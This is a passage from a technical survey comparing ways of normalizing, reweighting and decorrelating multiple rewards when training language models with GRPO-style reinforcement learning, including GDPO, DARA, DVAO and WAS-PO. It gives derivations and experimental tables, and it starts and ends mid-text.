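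Their comparisons on science questions also show a smaller benefit than those in *GDPO*. They combined scores for accuracy, correct format and both together, and averaged the results over two benchmarks. GDPO scored 45.0 against 41.4 for GRPO on the summed rewards with one model, 63.3 against 63.2 with another and 68.0 against 68.7 with a third. It is unclear whether they tested GDPO as published, because the formula they print for it normalizes the final sum within each group instead of over the batch, which would give (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages again.

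Liang and colleagues propose training a separate policy for each reward, plus one that captures failures of any kind, and mixing their predictions when the model generates text. The policies share one network, so the objectives can still affect each other. The mixture also needs a weight for each reward, but a developer can change those weights after training and see directly how the responses change.

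## Correcting for rewards that rarely vary

GDPO normalizes each reward within its group, so the rewards that vary in a group all have the same spread there. Their influence over a whole batch can still be very unequal, because a reward contributes only in groups where its values differ. Suppose a batch has 100 groups and two 0-or-1 rewards, one for answering correctly and one for citing a source. If correctness varies in 99 groups and citation in 15, the batch provides far fewer comparisons for citation than for correctness.

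### Active groups and advantage energy

*Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls a group active for a reward if the reward's values differ within the group. A reward's active-group density, written $d_k$ here, is the share of groups in the batch that are active for it. The reward's advantage energy $E_k$ is the sum of its squared normalized advantages over the batch.

The energy depends only on the density. In an active group of $G$ responses, with $G-1$ in the denominator of the variance,

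$$\sum_{j=1}^{G}\left(\frac{r_k(x,y_j)-\bar r_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}\right)^2 = \frac{(G-1)\,\sigma_k(x)^2}{\sigma_k(x)^2} = G-1$$

An inactive group contributes zero. For a batch of $B$ groups, the total is therefore

$$E_k = B\,d_k\,(G-1)$$

With groups of eight, the energy in the example is 693 for correctness and 105 for citation.

For a 0-or-1 reward that each response earns with probability $p$, the chance that a group is active is one minus the chance that all the responses earn it or none do:

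$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this is about 0.99 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.15 at $p = 0.02$, which are the densities in the example. The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a rule that the model follows 98% of the time also has a density of 0.15. A low density can therefore mean either that the model has barely begun to learn a rule or that it has nearly mastered it.

The density must be computed from the success probability $p$ of each prompt and then averaged over prompts. If a model always succeeds on half the prompts and always fails on the rest, using its overall success rate of 0.5 gives a density of 0.99, but the true density is zero.

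Larger groups raise the density. At $p = 0.02$, it is 8% for groups of four and 48% for groups of 32. Zheng and colleagues tested group sizes from 4 to 32 on a tool-calling task, always with 2,048 responses per step. Under every method tested, the reward for correct format reached 0.8 sooner with larger groups. GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 or 32. However, larger groups reduce the variety of prompts in each step, from 512 prompts with groups of four to 64 with groups of 32.

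### Amplifying the rare comparisons

Density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, multiplies each reward's normalized advantages by a weight. A weight of $w_k$ multiplies the energy by $w_k^2$, so a reward matches the energy of the most active one when $w_k^2 d_k = d_{\max}$. DARA uses the solution up to a cap $c$:

$$w_k = \min\!\left(c,\ \sqrt{\frac{d_{\max}}{d_k}}\right)$$

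A reward that isn't active in any group keeps a weight of 1. In the example, the citation reward has a weight of about 2.6. In the mathematics experiments, weights were capped at 5, so the cap applied when a reward was active less than 1/25 as often as the most active one.

The square-root weight gives the rewards equal energy, but they can still push the policy by different amounts. If every active group pushed with the same strength and in a consistent direction, citation would supply 15 × 2.6 = 39 units of push and correctness would supply 99. Under an assumption about how gradients vary together, the weight equalizes the random fluctuation in each reward's gradient. It multiplies the useful signal by the same factor as the fluctuation, so a rare reward gains influence but its signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

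DARA has two variants. DARA-Sym applies the weight to all advantages, while DARA-Asym applies it only to positive ones. The table compares them for a group of eight responses where one differs from the rest and the weight is 2.6.

| Group | Response | Before DARA | DARA-Sym | DARA-Asym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success | the success | 2.47 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| One success | each failure | −0.35 | −0.9 | −0.35 |
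| One failure | the failure | −2.47 | −6.4 | −2.47 |
| One failure | each success | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

DARA-Asym amplifies a rare success almost fully but leaves the penalty for a rare failure unchanged. This is meant to avoid punishing a correct answer too harshly for, say, being too long.

Zheng and colleagues repeated GDPO's tool-calling experiment with five seeds per method. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. Most of the advantage had disappeared by step 100, when DARA-Sym led GDPO by 0.8 points of accuracy on that model and 0.5 points on the 3-billion-parameter one. DARA helped more when a third reward limited the model's reasoning to 16 words. Adding this reward lowered format compliance from 97.1% to 94.4% under GDPO, but only from 97.6% to 97.4% under DARA-Sym.

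The experiments on mathematics rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward rarely varied because it was easy to earn. Nearly every response soon met the limit, so few groups contained both short and overlong responses. DARA sped up the rise from 80% to 99% compliance with the limit. Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 80% at step 20 with GDPO and both DARA variants, but it reached 99% at step 59 with DARA-Sym, step 66 with DARA-Asym and step 111 with GDPO.

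The next table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks at step 50, then the share of responses over the limit.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.9%, 65.2% | 68.2%, 33.6% | 64.7%, 56.2% |
| GRPO | 45.5%, 11.0% | 62.1%, 8.1% | 58.3%, 9.7% |
| GDPO | 44.1%, 8.7% | 60.8%, 7.6% | 57.5%, 6.8% |
| DARA-Asym | 45.8%, 8.2% | 60.3%, 4.4% | 58.3%, 3.7% |
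| DARA-Sym | 44.4%, 5.2% | 58.8%, 1.7% | 56.0%, 1.1% |

DARA-Sym had the fewest overlong responses on every model, but it was also the least accurate on the two larger models. A developer who wants strict compliance might accept that, but one who cares mainly about correct answers would not want extra weight on a length limit that the model already meets. Adjusting the weight during training helped a little. With a fixed length weight of 5, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 1.2 points less accurate than with DARA-Asym, though it also exceeded the limit slightly less often.

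DARA has almost no effect with learned reward models, because they hardly ever give two responses exactly the same score. Nearly every group is therefore active, and every density and weight is close to 1. Raising the threshold for counting a group as active would not help, because Zheng and colleagues apply it to the normalized advantages, which are about the same size in any group with some variation. A developer would have to set a minimum for the standard deviation of the raw scores instead.

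### Giving less weight to objectives already met

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. Their method, saturation-aware reweighting, multiplies the normalized advantages by

$$w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average reward over the batch, and $r_k^{\min}$ and $r_k^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the reward can take. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO.

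Suppose 95% of responses in a batch meet a length limit and 40% are correct. On one hard problem, two of eight answers are short but wrong, two are correct but too long, and four are wrong and too long. GDPO gives the short wrong answers and the long correct ones the same total, 1.62 − 0.54 = 1.08. With $\gamma = 0.75$, the weights are 0.11 for length and 0.68 for correctness, so before the final batch normalization the total is −0.20 for the short wrong answers and 1.05 for the long correct ones. In this example, training discourages the short wrong answers instead of encouraging them once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.44.

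Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with rewards for correctness and for staying well under 2,048 tokens. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 42.6% with GDPO and 49.9% with $\gamma = 0.75$. Answers averaged 487 tokens with GDPO and 856 with $\gamma = 0.75$, so part of the gain probably came from letting the model reason at greater length. Before this training, the model scored 47.8% but used 2,212 tokens.

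A related method, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), allows a comparison at equal length. It weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. In the test by Wang and colleagues, SAW reached 47.4% with 855 tokens. The 2.5-point gap between the two methods is not much larger than the variation between runs, and each method had only two or three runs.

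He and colleagues argue that once a reward is nearly saturated, its remaining variation is mostly noise, which GDPO then scales up to the size of a real signal. This is plausible for graded scores that hover around 0.95. It is wrong for exact checks such as a length limit, because a response that fails the check is in fact too long. The last few failures may also matter most. If 98% of answers are harmless, a developer may care more about fixing the other 2% than about making the harmless ones more helpful, but both methods would shift training away from fixing that 2%.

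SAW improved tool calling only slightly, raising GDPO's overall accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on a 3-billion-parameter one. Verma reports that a GDPO run with five rewards failed, apparently because the correctness signal was diluted by the other four, which fits the argument for reducing some weights. Three modified versions also failed, but one of them ran out of memory, so these logs are closer to anecdotes than to a controlled test.

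Neither method is easy to apply to Bradley-Terry scores, which have an arbitrary zero and no maximum. If the scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, their coefficient of variation is 0.5. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the preferences unchanged but lowers the coefficient to 0.08. He et al. suggest measuring from the lowest score in the batch when the bounds are unknown, but then one unusually bad response can change a reward's weight.

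### DVAO restores the balance of the raw scores

Dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization (DVAO) looks like another way of reweighting GDPO. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, weight each normalized reward by its standard deviation within the group, in order to favour strong signals over noisy ones with little variation:

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k(x)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l(x)} \cdot \frac{r_k(x,y_i)-\bar r_k(x)}{\sigma_k(x)}$$

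The two factors of $\sigma_k(x)$ cancel, which leaves

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\big(r_k(x,y_i)-\bar r_k(x)\big)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l(x)}$$

The numerator is the centred weighted sum of the raw scores, exactly as in ordinary GRPO. GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the sum, $\sigma_S(x)$, and DVAO by the weighted sum of the standard deviations. Both divisors are the same for every response in the group, so the advantages differ only by a common factor:

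$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sigma_S(x)}{\sum_l w_l\,\sigma_l(x)}\; A_i^{\text{GRPO}}$$

Within a prompt, DVAO therefore undoes GDPO's separate normalization, restores the balance of the raw scores and changes only the size of the step. The factor that scales the step is never above 1. For two rewards with equal $w_k\sigma_k(x)$ and a correlation of $\rho$, it is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, or 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 0.5 if the correlation is −0.5. DVAO takes smaller steps on prompts where the rewards conflict, so those prompts count for less in the batch, which can still shift the overall balance between the rewards. *CorrGRPO* proves a similar result for another change of divisor, which keeps the direction of each group's gradient the same but can change its share of the batch.

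Jiang and colleagues also point out that DVAO's response to a change in one score depends on the other rewards, and describe this as a form of regularization across objectives. GRPO has the same property, because its divisor also depends on all the rewards.

Because of this cancellation, DVAO would give harmlessness only 1% of the weight on the question about caramelizing onions, where the standard deviation was 0.02 for harmlessness scores and 2 for helpfulness scores. Noise would no longer decide the result. But if one reward model's scores always spread four times as widely as another's, DVAO brings that mismatch back in full, so a developer using it with reward models should first divide each model's scores by a fixed standard deviation. If only one reward varies in a group, the factor is 1, so even a reward with a tiny nominal weight gets a full-size update, as it does in GRPO.

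DARA instead gives extra weight to a reward that seldom varies. The table shows how much weight each method gives the normalized scores of a 0-or-1 reward in groups of eight responses, relative to a reward that half the responses earn.

| Method | Reward that 2% of responses earn | Reward that 98% of responses earn |
|---|---|---|
| DARA | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Saturation-aware, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 1.7 | 0.09 |
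| SAW | 7 | 0.14 |
| DVAO, when one response differs | 0.66 | 0.66 |

DVAO is vulnerable to noise with a wide spread. Wang and colleagues corrupted a length reward by setting it to zero for a random 30% of responses. Compared with uncorrupted runs, correctness fell by 10.2 points with DVAO, which was nearly all of the model's gain from training. It fell by 5.9 points with GDPO and 2.1 with saturation-aware reweighting at $\gamma = 0.75$. Each figure comes from a single run. With 10% of responses corrupted, no method lost more than 0.4 points.

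### Conflicting results for GDPO and DVAO

Jiang and colleagues trained two base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on mathematics for 500 steps. They rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, then the share of responses within the limit.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.8%, 90.4% | 33.3%, 94.3% |
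| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9%, 77.8% | 52.6%, 63.5% |
| GRPO on the weighted sum | 39.0%, 96.4% | 46.3%, 98.7% |
| GDPO without its batch step | 38.8%, 96.2% | 45.4%, 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4%, 97.8% | 14.7%, 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2%, 99.9% | 47.5%, 99.9% |

GDPO left both models less accurate than before training. Normalizing each reward separately can't be the whole cause, because the version without the final batch normalization did about as well as GRPO. That final step only rescales the advantages, but the factor can be large. Wang and colleagues show that for a single reward it is $\sqrt{B/M}$ when only $M$ of the $B$ groups are active, or about 3.2 when a tenth of them are. The mathematics training runs in *GDPO* and those of Zheng and colleagues filtered out groups without a useful signal, which keeps the factor small. Jiang and colleagues list no such filter among their settings.

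This might explain the collapse, but nobody has tested it. The optimizer in these runs, AdamW, largely cancels lasting changes in the size of the gradients, so the cause could also be a fault in the implementation. In contrast, *GDPO* found that training occasionally failed without the batch step.

DVAO's lead over GRPO on the weighted sum was 3.2 points on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger. Both methods update the model in the same direction for every prompt, so the lead must come from the size of the steps or from chance. Chance is hard to rule out because the results come from one trained model per method.

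Zheng and colleagues found no collapse. In their mathematics runs, GDPO's accuracy at step 50 was within 1.5 points of DVAO's on all three models. But those models could already reason at length, and a third to two thirds of their responses exceeded the length limit before training. The base models, by contrast, met the limit more than 90% of the time.

Both studies also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to call tools and tested it on version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard. Each cell gives average accuracy, then format compliance.

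| Training | Jiang and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.1%, 5.7% | 28.6%, 32.8% |
| GRPO on the sum | 51.0%, 60.5% | 52.6%, 88.8% |
| GDPO | 52.7%, 65.9% | 53.7%, 96.6% |
| DVAO | 56.7%, 76.7% | 54.2%, 97.0% |

DVAO's accuracy was 4 points higher than GDPO's in one study and half a point higher in the other. GDPO led by 1.7 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which only Zheng and colleagues tested. Even the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored very differently in the two studies, so their testing procedures can't have been equivalent.

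The training differed too. Jiang and colleagues scaled both rewards to lie between 0 and 1, while Zheng and colleagues let correctness range from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. This difference doesn't affect GDPO, but it does affect DVAO, which keeps the balance of the raw scores, and it probably put DVAO at a disadvantage on format in the second study. The first study also trained for 500 steps with groups of 16, while the second trained for 100 steps with groups of 4.

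A third comparison slightly favors GDPO instead. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 42.6% for GDPO and 40.0% for DVAO, over three runs each. On a separate set of problems, the average correctness reward was almost the same, at 0.448 for GDPO and 0.452 for DVAO.

These results do not establish that either method is better in general, or that GDPO usually collapses on mathematics. A fair test would run both methods in the same code on the same base model, with several seeds, both with and without group filtering. It would also run GRPO on rewards rescaled by fixed standard deviations, to separate the effect of DVAO's step size from that of the balance between the rewards.

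## Handling correlated rewards

Suppose a helpfulness reward model and a thoroughness reward model both score long answers higher. Z-scoring puts their rewards on a common scale, but length still counts twice in the sum. If length explains half the variance of each z-scored reward and the rest is uncorrelated between them, the rewards have a correlation of 0.5. Their sum then has a variance of 3, and length accounts for 2 of that, or two thirds. With four such rewards, length would account for 80% of the variance of the sum.

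Response length is a realistic example of something that can make rewards correlate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present, in which scores rise with length independently of content quality. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model to rate responses on 19 objectives and found that most of the ratings correlated highly with its verbosity rating.

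Decorrelation is a linear transform that makes several rewards uncorrelated and gives each unit variance. Statisticians call it whitening, but RLHF code often uses that word for z-scoring. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and von Werra, 2023) shows that the `whiten` function in OpenAI's 2019 code works on one set of values at a time, so it can't remove a correlation between two rewards. GDPO can't either, because it normalizes each reward separately.

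### What decorrelation does to the weights

Let $A$ be the vector of a response's z-scored rewards, $w$ the vector of weights and $\Sigma$ the correlation matrix of the rewards. Olaleye and colleagues define the decorrelated components as

$$c = \Sigma^{-1/2}A, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad A = \Sigma^{1/2}c$$

Their covariance is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I$, so they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Substituting them into the two possible sums gives

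$$w^\top A = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)^\top c, \qquad\qquad w^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}A = w^\top c$$

Adding z-scored rewards applies the weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ to the components. Decorrelating first applies $w$ itself. The second sum is still a weighted sum of the z-scored rewards, with weights $v = \Sigma^{-1/2}w$. For two rewards with weights $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, these are

$$v_1 = \frac{g+h}{2}, \quad v_2 = \frac{g-h}{2}, \qquad \text{where} \quad g = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}, \quad h = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

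Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1, thoroughness has a weight of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.6. The ordinary weighted sum of z-scored rewards gives the decorrelated components weights of 1.11 and 0.79, so thoroughness counts for 71% as much as helpfulness instead of half as much. Applying the intended weights to the decorrelated components instead gives the z-scored rewards weights of 0.99 and 0.20. If the raw scores have standard deviations of 4 and 1, their weights are 0.25 and 0.20 with decorrelation and 0.25 and 0.50 without it. With decorrelation, a one-point gain in raw thoroughness offsets a 0.8-point loss in raw helpfulness, instead of a 2-point loss.

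With equal weights, $h$ is zero and decorrelation multiplies both rewards by the same number, so length would still account for two thirds of the variance in the opening example. Decorrelation can only reduce the pair's influence relative to other rewards. If a developer adds an uncorrelated harmlessness reward with the same weight, decorrelation lowers the pair's share of the variance from 75% to 67%. The share after decorrelation is 67% no matter how similar the two rewards are, whereas merging two identical rewards into one would lower it to 50%.

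### Why ZCA

Any matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$ decorrelates the rewards. There are infinitely many such matrices, and they differ by a rotation. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares the common choices. Zero-phase component analysis (ZCA) uses the symmetric matrix $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. For z-scored rewards, it maximizes the sum of the correlations between each decorrelated reward and its original. Principal component analysis (PCA) puts as much of the shared variation as possible into the first component. Cholesky decorrelation processes the rewards in order and leaves one of them unchanged.

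The choice matters because the developer's weights apply to the components. In the example with weights of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6, the resulting weights on the z-scored rewards are:

| Method | Helpfulness | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|
| No decorrelation | 1 | 0.5 |
| ZCA | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| PCA | 1.12 | 0 |
| PCA, with the sign of the second component flipped | 0 | 1.12 |
| Cholesky, leaving helpfulness unchanged | 0.63 | 0.63 |
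| Cholesky, leaving thoroughness unchanged | 1.25 | −0.25 |

PCA replaces the two rewards with one component for what they share and another for how they differ, so a weight meant for thoroughness applies to the difference instead. The sign of each component is also arbitrary unless a convention fixes it, and the components can swap order when code re-estimates the matrix for every batch. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (2018), which applied these transforms inside neural networks, found that ZCA avoids this problem by rotating the components back to the original axes. *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020) reports that networks using PCA on batches hardly converge.

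### Three readings of a weight

Whether correlated rewards need any correction depends on what a weight is supposed to weight. Olaleye and colleagues distinguish three readings.

If each weight represents how much the reward itself is worth, correlation between the rewards needs no correction. For example, if accuracy and clear formatting are both valuable, an answer that has both deserves credit for both, even if they usually occur together. Dividing the rewards by fixed standard deviations changes the units of the weights but not this conclusion.

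Each weight may instead apply to the decorrelated component closest to its reward, which calls for ZCA. Olaleye and colleagues interpret weights this way because they think a correlation between length and accuracy should not increase a weight of 0.3 on length.

Finally, each weight can be treated as the desired covariance between the combined reward and the corresponding z-scored reward. This requires multiplying the z-scored rewards by the coefficients $\Sigma^{-1}w$, which are 1.09 and −0.16 in the example. With two rewards, the one with the smaller weight gets a negative coefficient whenever the correlation exceeds $b/a$, which is only 0.5 here. Olaleye and colleagues do not pursue this option.

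A correlation matrix doesn't show why two rewards move together. If the shared part is a bias toward length, it should be reduced. If both reward models measure the same real quality with independent errors, the shared part is the signal and the difference between the rewards is mostly error. In that case, ZCA whitening shrinks the signal and, when the weights are unequal, enlarges the error. Without a specific reason to distrust what the rewards have in common, it is safer to assume that the correlation needs no correction.

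### When the lighter reward changes sign

In the formula for two rewards, $v_2$ can be negative. For $a > b > 0$, this happens when

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}} > \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

Squaring both sides and clearing the fractions gives $(a-b)^2(1+\rho) > (a+b)^2(1-\rho)$. Collecting the terms in $\rho$ gives $2\rho(a^2+b^2) > 4ab$, so the condition is

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The threshold correlation is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3, and 0.20 for weights of 1 and 0.1. Above that correlation, training favours lowering the lighter reward whenever the heavier one stays the same. The table shows the resulting weights on the z-scored rewards when the developer asks for weights of 1 and 0.3.

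| Correlation | Heavier reward | Lighter reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 |

The reversal is easy to miss in training logs. When the two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, the lighter one still has a correlation of 0.83 with the combined reward, because it moves closely with the heavier one. Its variance share, however, is −160%, which reveals the reversal.

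With two rewards, decorrelation never causes a reversal if their weights are equal or their correlation is negative. If helpfulness and harmlessness are negatively correlated, for example, decorrelation raises the relative weight of the reward with the smaller weight. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, with three or more rewards, as two become nearly identical while the others stay distinct, decorrelation gives those two nearly equal and opposite weights, unless their original weights were equal.

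### WAS-PO on tool calling

Olaleye and colleagues propose Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization (WAS-PO), which z-scores each reward over the whole batch. It keeps a running average of the correlation matrix, applies ZCA whitening, sums the components using the chosen weights, and z-scores the total over the batch.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained for 500 steps to call tools, with eight prompts per step and four responses per prompt. The rewards were accuracy and format, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Some runs added a length reward with a weight of 0.3, and others added both the length reward and a structure reward with a weight of 0.2. Every reward except accuracy was zero unless the accuracy reward was positive, so the rewards were strongly correlated, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.80.

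Each cell shows the average weighted reward during training, then the accuracy reward on 500 held-out prompts. Training rewards can't be compared between rows because adding rewards raises the maximum possible total.

| Rewards | Seeds | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.986, 0.479 | 0.985, 0.474 | 0.970, 0.457 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.013, 0.397 | 1.089, 0.446 | 1.130, 0.438 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.116, 0.519 | 1.257, 0.516 | 1.306, 0.486 |

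WAS-PO's training reward was 1.5% lower than GDPO's with two rewards, 3.8% higher with three and 3.9% higher with four. The direction of each difference was the same in every seed. But WAS-PO's held-out accuracy was lower than GDPO's in all three settings. The differences with two and three rewards were not statistically significant, and the held-out figures for four rewards come from only two of the three seeds. GRPO matched or beat both methods on held-out accuracy with two and four rewards.

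The comparison also mixes two changes, because WAS-PO both decorrelates the rewards and normalizes over the batch instead of within each prompt. To separate them, Olaleye and colleagues ran a version with batch normalization but no decorrelation, using only two rewards and three seeds. It scored 0.965 in training, compared with 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO on the same seeds. This suggests that batch normalization caused WAS-PO's lower score with two rewards, but the gap between 0.965 and 0.972 is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of one seed.

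Nobody ran this control with three or four rewards, so the gains there may not come from decorrelation. One alternative explanation is the length reward, which varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among responses with a positive accuracy reward. When all four responses to a prompt fell in this range, GDPO scaled their small length differences up to the same scale as large ones, whereas batch normalization divided them by a much larger standard deviation.

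### Correct answers without the requested format

Olaleye and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One reward, with a weight of 1, was for a correct answer. The other, with a weight of 0.3, was for a correct answer in the requested format. At step 10, the model earned the first 67.5% of the time and the second 66.6% of the time. For two 0-or-1 rewards where earning the second requires earning the first, the correlation is

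$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_1)}{p_1(1-p_2)}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which responses earn them. This gives 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.55. At these rates, before the final batch normalization, a wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.4, a correct and formatted answer gets 0.6, and a correct but unformatted answer gets 4.9. The best answer by the developer's standards therefore gets an eighth of the encouragement given to one that ignores the format.

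| Training | Answers counted | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | correct | 69.1% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| GDPO | correct and formatted | 67.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| WAS-PO | correct | 67.5% | 69.7% | 80.6% |
| WAS-PO | correct and formatted | 66.6% | 27.7% | 13.2% |

Under WAS-PO, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, averaged over three seeds. As the model stopped following the format, the true correlation dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, which should have ended the reversal. But the running average gave each new batch a weight of only 1%, so unless new batches had negative correlations, the average stayed above the threshold until at least step 58.

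High correlation was not enough to cause the collapse. In the tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, some estimated correlations reached 1.000, but no run collapsed. The length reward had little room to fall among responses with a positive accuracy reward, whereas in the mathematics run the model could lose the whole format reward without losing accuracy.

The experiments did not use learned reward models, but the same algebra applies to them. If a harmlessness model correlates strongly with a more heavily weighted helpfulness model, decorrelation could train the policy to produce more harmful answers. Olaleye and colleagues advise against decorrelating a safety reward if its weight on the raw scores could become negative.

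### Estimating the correlations

Small batches give imprecise correlations. For roughly normal scores, the standard error is about $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of independent responses. With 32 responses and a true correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.11. If two rewards are weighted 1 and 0.3, the second ends up with a weight of 0.04 when the estimate is one standard error too low and −0.15 when it is one standard error too high. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, which can make the error larger.

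The error grows quickly when rewards are nearly redundant. Olaleye and colleagues prove an upper bound on the mean squared error of $v$ that is proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{\lambda^3 (N-1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of rewards and $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the eigenvalues of the true and estimated correlation matrices. For two positively correlated rewards, the smallest eigenvalue is $1-\rho$, so going from a correlation of 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound 125 times larger. The bound is loose. With three rewards at step 100, it was 7.3, while the squared size of the correction itself was 0.25.

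Averaging over more batches reduces the noise but makes the estimates slower to reflect real changes, as the mathematics run showed. Shrinkage, which pulls estimated correlations toward zero, lowered the largest estimate in the two-reward tool-calling runs from 0.87 to 0.37 but didn't improve the training reward. A developer could instead estimate $\Sigma$ once from several thousand responses, after subtracting each prompt's mean from every reward. WAS-PO skips that subtraction, so differences between easy and hard prompts also affect its correlation estimates.

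### Two other uses of correlation

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes applying ZCA while training Meituan's language model LongCat-Flash. The method, RDPO, first normalizes each reward using quantiles, then decorrelates only the rewards that occur together in a task. It weights these rewards equally, which rules out a reversal when there are two.

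On a smaller model, adding decorrelation to GDPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 78.6 to 81.3, and the score on AIME 2024 from 58.5 to 60.3. Five other scores changed by between −0.2 and 1.2 points. Three of the four training tasks had only two rewards. If those rewards had equal variances after normalization, decorrelation changed only the size of the advantages on these tasks, so some of the gain may come from a different balance between tasks. On the full-size model, Bai and colleagues compared their complete method with GRPO but not with GDPO, so those results do not show the effect of decorrelation alone.

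*CorrGRPO* divides the centred weighted sum by the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix. For two identical rewards, the weighted sum doubles and the divisor is 2, so the duplicate doesn't double the advantage. But the division changes only the size of each group's update, so two duplicates can still outweigh a third reward on the same prompt.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming with this method and seven rewards passed an average of 51.5% of problems over four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for GRPO and 48.9% for GDPO. Accounting for the correlations may not explain the gain. The method's divisor, unlike GRPO's, does not grow with the spread of the scores, so groups with more varied scores get larger updates. GRPO without its division has the same property, but the main experiments did not include it.

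### Simpler options

When two reward models measure nearly the same thing, the simplest remedy is to drop one, or to average their z-scores and give the average a single weight. Averaging also reduces errors that the two models don't share. Olaleye and colleagues also recommend merging near-duplicate rewards, although their own experiments with three and four rewards included some.

If the shared factor is known, a developer can remove it directly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from every other rating:

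$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is chosen so that the adjusted reward has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes only what the rewards share through verbosity, whereas ZCA removes all correlation between them.

Removing the effect of length from reward scores can make them less accurate, because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two other length corrections. Both reduced the correlation between score and length, but lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimization toward others, such as a bias toward agreeing with the user.

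A developer who still wants ZCA can calculate its effect before training. With fixed statistics, it is equivalent to weighting each raw score by $v_k/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the reward's standard deviation. If those weights look reasonable, the developer can use them in a weighted sum. Setting any negative weight to zero prevents the reversal. Olaleye and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it.

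## Bounding each reward against a reference response

For any one prompt, z-scoring, per-prompt normalization and decorrelation all leave the combined reward linear in the raw scores, so a helpful enough answer can make up for any amount of harm. A nonlinear transform can prevent this by making each additional point of helpfulness worth less than the one before.

Such a transform needs a meaningful zero for every prompt. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 1 and −1. The logistic function, also called the sigmoid, turns these scores into 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46. If the reward model's arbitrary offset for this prompt were 5 points higher, the scores would be 6 and 4, and the gap after the sigmoid would be only 0.016. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes the offset, because both scores contain it. The combined reward is then

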